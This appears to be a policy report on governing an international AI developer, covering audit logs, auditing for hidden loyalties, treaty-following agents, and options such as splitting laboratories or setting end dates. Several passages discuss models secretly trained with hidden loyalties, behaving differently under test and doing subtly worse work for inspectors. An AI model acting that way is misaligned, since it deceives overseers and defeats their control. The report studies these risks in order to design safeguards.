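Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to record how staff use AI internally and to review the records for signs of tampering. At an international developer, the logging system could send each entry to several countries as soon as it was made. A director who ordered engineers to insert a hidden loyalty could not later erase the record of the order without help from every one of those countries.

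But a log contains only what the system records, so outsiders would have to trust whoever set it up. The director could also work on computers that were not connected to the logging system. Employees at AI companies can often use versions of models with few safety restrictions, which would be particularly useful for unlogged work. The developer could make these versions available only through a logged system that requires several people's permission, or not create them at all.

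The same paper suggests training AI systems to alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. This would partly replace the human whistleblowers lost to automation. The safeguard would fail if the director could retrain the systems not to send alerts, and people might ignore the alerts if false alarms were frequent.

### Rules built into the AI

MacAskill's draft treaty would ban the system from being loyal to any one country or person. Open loyalty would be a clear breach, but a ban cannot show whether the developer has secretly trained the system to break it. Testing may not reveal this either, because models may behave differently when tested than in ordinary use.

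Auditors can find some hidden aims if they have enough access. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. The experiment tested only one planted objective, and a director with more capable AI might hide one much better. Still, the result suggests that an inspector who can only talk to the model would be at a serious disadvantage. Davidson and colleagues would ideally also give auditors the training code and a history of every change to it.

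AI systems could also be made to obey the law, or a particular treaty. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that generally follow their users' instructions but refuse actions that would violate a chosen treaty. If the developer's charter were that treaty, the agents would refuse to start a training run the council had not approved. Governments might accept this more readily than inspections that exposed everything they used AI for. But inspectors would still have to verify that each government was using the treaty-following version.

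Treaties are also often ambiguous. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the general international rules for interpreting treaties, or setting up a special tribunal. Without a tribunal, whoever trained the agents could settle a disputed clause in practice, because thousands of agents would act on the same reading at once. The court that oversees the developer should therefore be able to order it to correct the agents' reading.

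An AI that follows a treaty perfectly can only be as fair as the treaty. The paper suggests that governments could ban AI from helping with coups against governments that are "democratically elected or simply incumbent". A dictator might gladly sign such a treaty and then claim it also forbade AI from helping his opponents organize.

### AI help for the overseers

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful AI with several independent groups, but sharing some capabilities more widely than others. Auditors should have AI that can do AI research, to look for hidden loyalties. AI that is good at strategy should be shared as widely as is safe, including with politicians from all parties. They would have several government bodies oversee military capabilities rather than share them widely. For a global developer, the council, court, assembly and inspectorate would each need access to some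 of this AI.

Overseers with the same model as the developer would still get less help from it if they could run far fewer copies. If the developer ran 30,000 agents, as Anthropic did in August, an inspectorate with 0.1% as much computing power could run only about 30. Inspectors would not need 30,000, because checking work often takes less effort than doing it, but a budget that seemed generous for human inspectors might be far too small for AI ones.

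The overseers would also have to trust the developer that supplied the model. A model secretly loyal to the director could do excellent work for the director and subtly worse work for inspectors. The inspectors could compare its answers with those of older versions and of weaker models that other companies could still legally build. They could also give it records with planted faults to see whether it reported them. It might pass that test and still conceal the one fault that mattered to the director, so some inspectors should always work without it.

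Better analysis helps only if someone acts on it. Bullock and colleagues describe an AI system that flagged fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspections confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. An AI inspectorate could avoid this by assigning each serious warning to a named person with a deadline and automatically pausing the training run if nobody responded in time.

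## Would dividing the body or setting an end date work better?

So far this report has assumed that one organization trains the models, holds the weights and supplies the AI that its inspectors use. A critic could conclude that no overseers will control such an organization for long, and that the founders should never create it. The founders could instead split its work among separate bodies or laboratories, or set its monopoly to end on a fixed date.

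### Separating the developer from its regulator

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to help companies build nuclear power plants and ensure that the plants were safe. In the mid-1960s, researchers working for the Commission estimated that a severe reactor accident could do much more damage than an earlier study had suggested. The Commission did not release their work until 1973. Scientists at its own laboratories doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as designed, and some testified about this at public hearings in 1972.

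Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons production. Congress acted partly because of the conflict of interest and partly because it wanted one agency to work on energy supply after the 1973 oil embargo.

The split did not immediately change how people worked. The new regulator inherited the old Commission's safety staff, and a presidential inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old attitude of promoting nuclear power had survived. Congress also kept its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had championed nuclear power while overseeing it, until 1977.

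An AI charter could give the developer and the regulator separate heads, budgets and staff. The convention by Cass-Beggs and colleagues roughly does this, whereas Miotti and Wasil would let MAGIC both build AI and decide what everyone else may build. Under a split, the official who refuses a license would not also have to explain why the developer's new model is late. But both bodies would answer to the same governments, which could pressure both if they wanted a powerful model quickly. The regulator would also need its own experts and computers, because it would not be very independent if it relied on the developer for research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, still buys much of its research from laboratories that the Department of Energy owns.

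### A body that builds nothing

Many people who call for an "IAEA for AI" want an inspectorate instead of a joint laboratory. They argue that the world lacks enforcement more than it lacks research, and that founding a new agency would be much easier than merging rival companies. An inspectorate would hold no frontier weights and have no product to release, so its director would have far less power to abuse. But companies would keep competing up to whatever limit it enforced, and the inspectorate would still need to be independent of them, just as a single developer's inspectors would need to be independent of that developer.

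A treaty body could go further and forbid superintelligence. One draft treaty of this kind would create a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries, each with one vote and no veto. The agency's director could change the limits on computing power immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible use of an end date because the director can act quickly but cannot keep the new limit by preventing a vote.

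Such an agency would still have considerable power, since it could close a laboratory on a pretext. But it would have no superintelligence to use in defying its members. The main disadvantage is that it would also lack superintelligence if a secret project broke the ban, so it would depend on finding the project early and on governments willing to stop it. A ban would also delay whatever benefits the forbidden systems might bring, which a joint laboratory is supposed to deliver safely.

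### Several laboratories under one treaty

If governments want to build advanced AI together, they could license several laboratories, each with its own director, staff and data centers. The laboratories could test one another's models for hidden loyalties, and an engineer who lost her job for reporting a problem could work at another laboratory.

Davidson and Hadshar compared one Western AGI project with several. They think merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, but call this very uncertain. Their reasoning depends on three effects:

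- **Racing.** Western developers would stop racing one another, but China might respond by merging and speeding up its own projects. American leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it harder to pause.
- **Theft.** A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and more money to protect them. It would also be a more valuable target, and might attract serious attacks sooner.
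- **Concentration of power.** This would clearly increase. A single project could still let many companies adapt and sell its models, but only as a matter of policy, which its leaders could reverse. Competing projects have to sell good products to survive.

These arguments only partly apply to a global developer. If China joined, racing would be much less of a worry. But power would be even more concentrated, because no outside project would remain.

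Davidson and Hadshar assume that governments could regulate several projects well enough to limit racing and theft, though they acknowledge that this may be wrong. They put the risk from misalignment below 10%, and accept that someone who thinks AI takeover is more likely than they do might reasonably prefer a single project. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

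A commenter on their essay further objected that each new project adds another chance of building a disastrous AI system. If each project independently had a 5% chance of building one, five projects would together carry a 23% risk. The commenter also thought that an earlier, safe system would offer little protection, because attacking humanity is easier than defending it.

Davidson replied that one good laboratory might save the rest, by finding a reliable way to align AI or by proving that careful development can compete commercially. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. But he accepted that the single project could become the better option once AI could design weapons capable of destroying the world.

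A treaty could answer part of the objection by limiting the total number of frontier training runs. Five laboratories taking turns would then carry out no more runs than one. The commenter would call this centralization, since one body would decide who may train what, but Davidson reserves the term for a single project that does all the training. His distinction is useful because a licensing body that never holds the model weights would be much less able to seize power than one that does.

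The laboratories would also need a rule to stop one of them from becoming a monopoly. Davidson and Hadshar suggest making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. This would keep rivals at most about a year behind if effective computing power grew tenfold a year, or six months if it grew a hundredfold, though six months might matter more at that pace.

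### What division would cost

Dividing the work among laboratories under one treaty would bring back some of the racing that a monopoly is supposed to end. The laboratories might still race for licenses, staff and prestige, and their host countries might encourage them. Sharing all revenue according to a fixed formula would reduce the financial reward for coming first, but not the prestige. However, teams within a single organization can race too, so the monopoly's advantage is smaller than it looks.

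More laboratories would also give thieves more places to try. If each of three laboratories had a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 27%. To bring this down to 10%, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 3.5%. A single theft could break the treaty's control, so shared security standards would matter more than they do for most divided institutions. Selling older weights to rivals would add to the problem, since each buyer would have to guard them too.

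Decisions would take longer because a laboratory, a regulator and perhaps a council would all have to agree to a training run. The delay is partly intentional, but it could be dangerous in an emergency, for example if all the laboratories had copied the same flawed training method. The regulator should therefore be able to stop every laboratory at once, but not to order any of them to start. As with an inspector's pause, each halt should expire unless a court or council extends it.

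### Companies with owners around the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), proposes leaving development to companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate these companies and could stop them from developing or releasing dangerous systems, but it would promise not to nationalize them. Bostrom describes the result as a kind of dual veto, since neither the company nor the government could easily act alone. He takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several.

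The plan is attractive mainly because it is close to what already exists. It relies on familiar property and company law, so it would not have to wait for a treaty, and private investors could pay for much of it. Foreign governments that owned shares would also have less reason to sabotage the project.

Bostrom argues that his open investment model would be fairer than an American government project. He compares their Gini coefficients, which run from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. But a project owned equally by everyone in MacAskill's nine founding countries, who make up about 9% of the world's population, would score 0.91 by the same method. By this measure, open investment is fairer than a national project, but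 not clearly fairer than an international one.

Owning shares is also different from controlling the company. In an example Bostrom offers only as an illustration, shares carry one, ten or a thousand votes. If founders held 1% of the company in thousand-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread too, but the basic model doesn't guarantee it.

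The dual veto may also weaken when it matters most. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly, so he suggests placing officials inside the company or creating a public-private partnership. The more closely the two sides work together, the less either can act as an independent check on the other. Bostrom intends the arrangement only for the period before full superintelligence, but promises to respect investors' property would make it hard to end, and shareholders would have reason to resist whatever came next.

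### How Intelsat replaced its first agreement

Intelsat's founders wanted to start quickly in 1964, so they adopted temporary rules and set a date for replacing them. The interim treaty required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference within three months of the report. The permanent arrangements had to protect existing investments and give every member a chance to influence general policy. Members aimed to have the permanent arrangements in force by 1 January 1970.

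The report arrived on time, in December 1968, and talks began the following February, but they took more than two years. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, a working group turned it into a draft, and a final conference agreed on the text in May 1971. Governments began signing it that August. It took effect on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations text, just over three years late.

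Intelsat kept working in the meantime because the interim treaty remained in force until the new one replaced it. This also let the United States keep its majority for three more years. Forethought's history of Intelsat reports that American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. They had little reason to hurry, but dozens of governments had to agree, so they may not have caused the delay.

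The United States could also have blocked the new terms. They needed approval from two-thirds of the members, who together had to hold two-thirds of the investment quotas, and the United States held more than half. It still accepted a cut in its share of the votes, from about 60% at the start to at most 40%. The new terms also required COMSAT to give up managing the system by 1979, and they loosened the monopoly by giving members a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems.

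By then the United States had used its early control to choose the type of satellite it preferred, and the network had covered the world since 1969, so the country lost less by giving up votes.

### Five years after AGI, or 2045

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought also begins with interim terms. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. He wants to avoid locking in major decisions, and a deadline gives members at least one occasion to reconsider them.

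However, it may be hard to say when the five years begin. AGI must be able to do essentially all economically useful work, so a system that was superhuman at hacking and weapons design but poor at plumbing might not qualify. Anyone who benefited from the interim terms would therefore have a reason to influence the expert committee that decides whether a system counts as AGI.

Five years could also be far too long. MacAskill considers it possible that AGI would make the economy double every year. If so, the economy would be 32 times as large by the deadline, and whoever controlled the project might already have made every important decision. A deadline tied to an earlier milestone, such as the first system that can do most AI research by itself, would let members renegotiate while they still had some leverage.

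The draft does not say what happens if the deadline is missed. If new terms counted as an amendment, they would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block them with its 52%. If the United States expected its lead in AGI to grow, it would have less reason to settle than it had at Intelsat, because each year of delay would strengthen its position.

### Who gains from failing to agree?

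A member is more likely to stall if it likes what happens when talks fail. The table shows how this could work under MacAskill's voting shares.

| What happens at the deadline if there is no agreement | Who gains from refusing to agree |
|---|---|
| Interim terms continue | The United States, which has most of the votes |
| The treaty lapses | Whoever can best build AI alone, probably the United States, which hosts half the data centers |
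| A court decides the new terms | Whoever expects the better ruling |
| Votes change by a formula in the original treaty | Members whose share would rise |

The UN's sanctions on Iraq show why it matters whether a measure continues or expires by default. The Security Council imposed them in 1990 without an end date. Later in the decade Russia and France wanted to ease them, but the United States and Britain could veto any resolution to lift them, and most stayed in place until 2003. If the sanctions had needed renewal every year, Russia or France could have ended them by vetoing the renewal.

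Power granted with a real end date can still become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, as the United States and other nuclear powers wanted. Countries without nuclear weapons received promises about disarmament and regular reviews, but could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. An AI charter could avoid this by allowing only short renewals, perhaps of three years, and requiring broad support for each one.

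The treaty behind the European Coal and Steel Community expired in 2002, after 50 years. The process was orderly because the European Community already existed and could take over its work and money. An AI developer would need an equally clear successor. Members could divide its cash, but they could not easily divide a model or prove that nobody had kept a copy. Unless the charter specified who would then hold the weights and keep existing systems safe, ending the monopoly might start the race it was supposed to prevent.

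The safest default may be to let the developer keep running existing services after a missed deadline but not start new frontier training runs. Votes could also shift automatically. If the American share fell by four percentage points a year, it would go from 52% to Intelsat's limit of 40% in three years. Smaller members might stall to gain votes, so the shift should stop at 40%.

None of this would bind a country that could already build superintelligence alone and was willing to break the treaty. The shift in votes should therefore begin before AGI arrives, while the United States still needs chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Japan.
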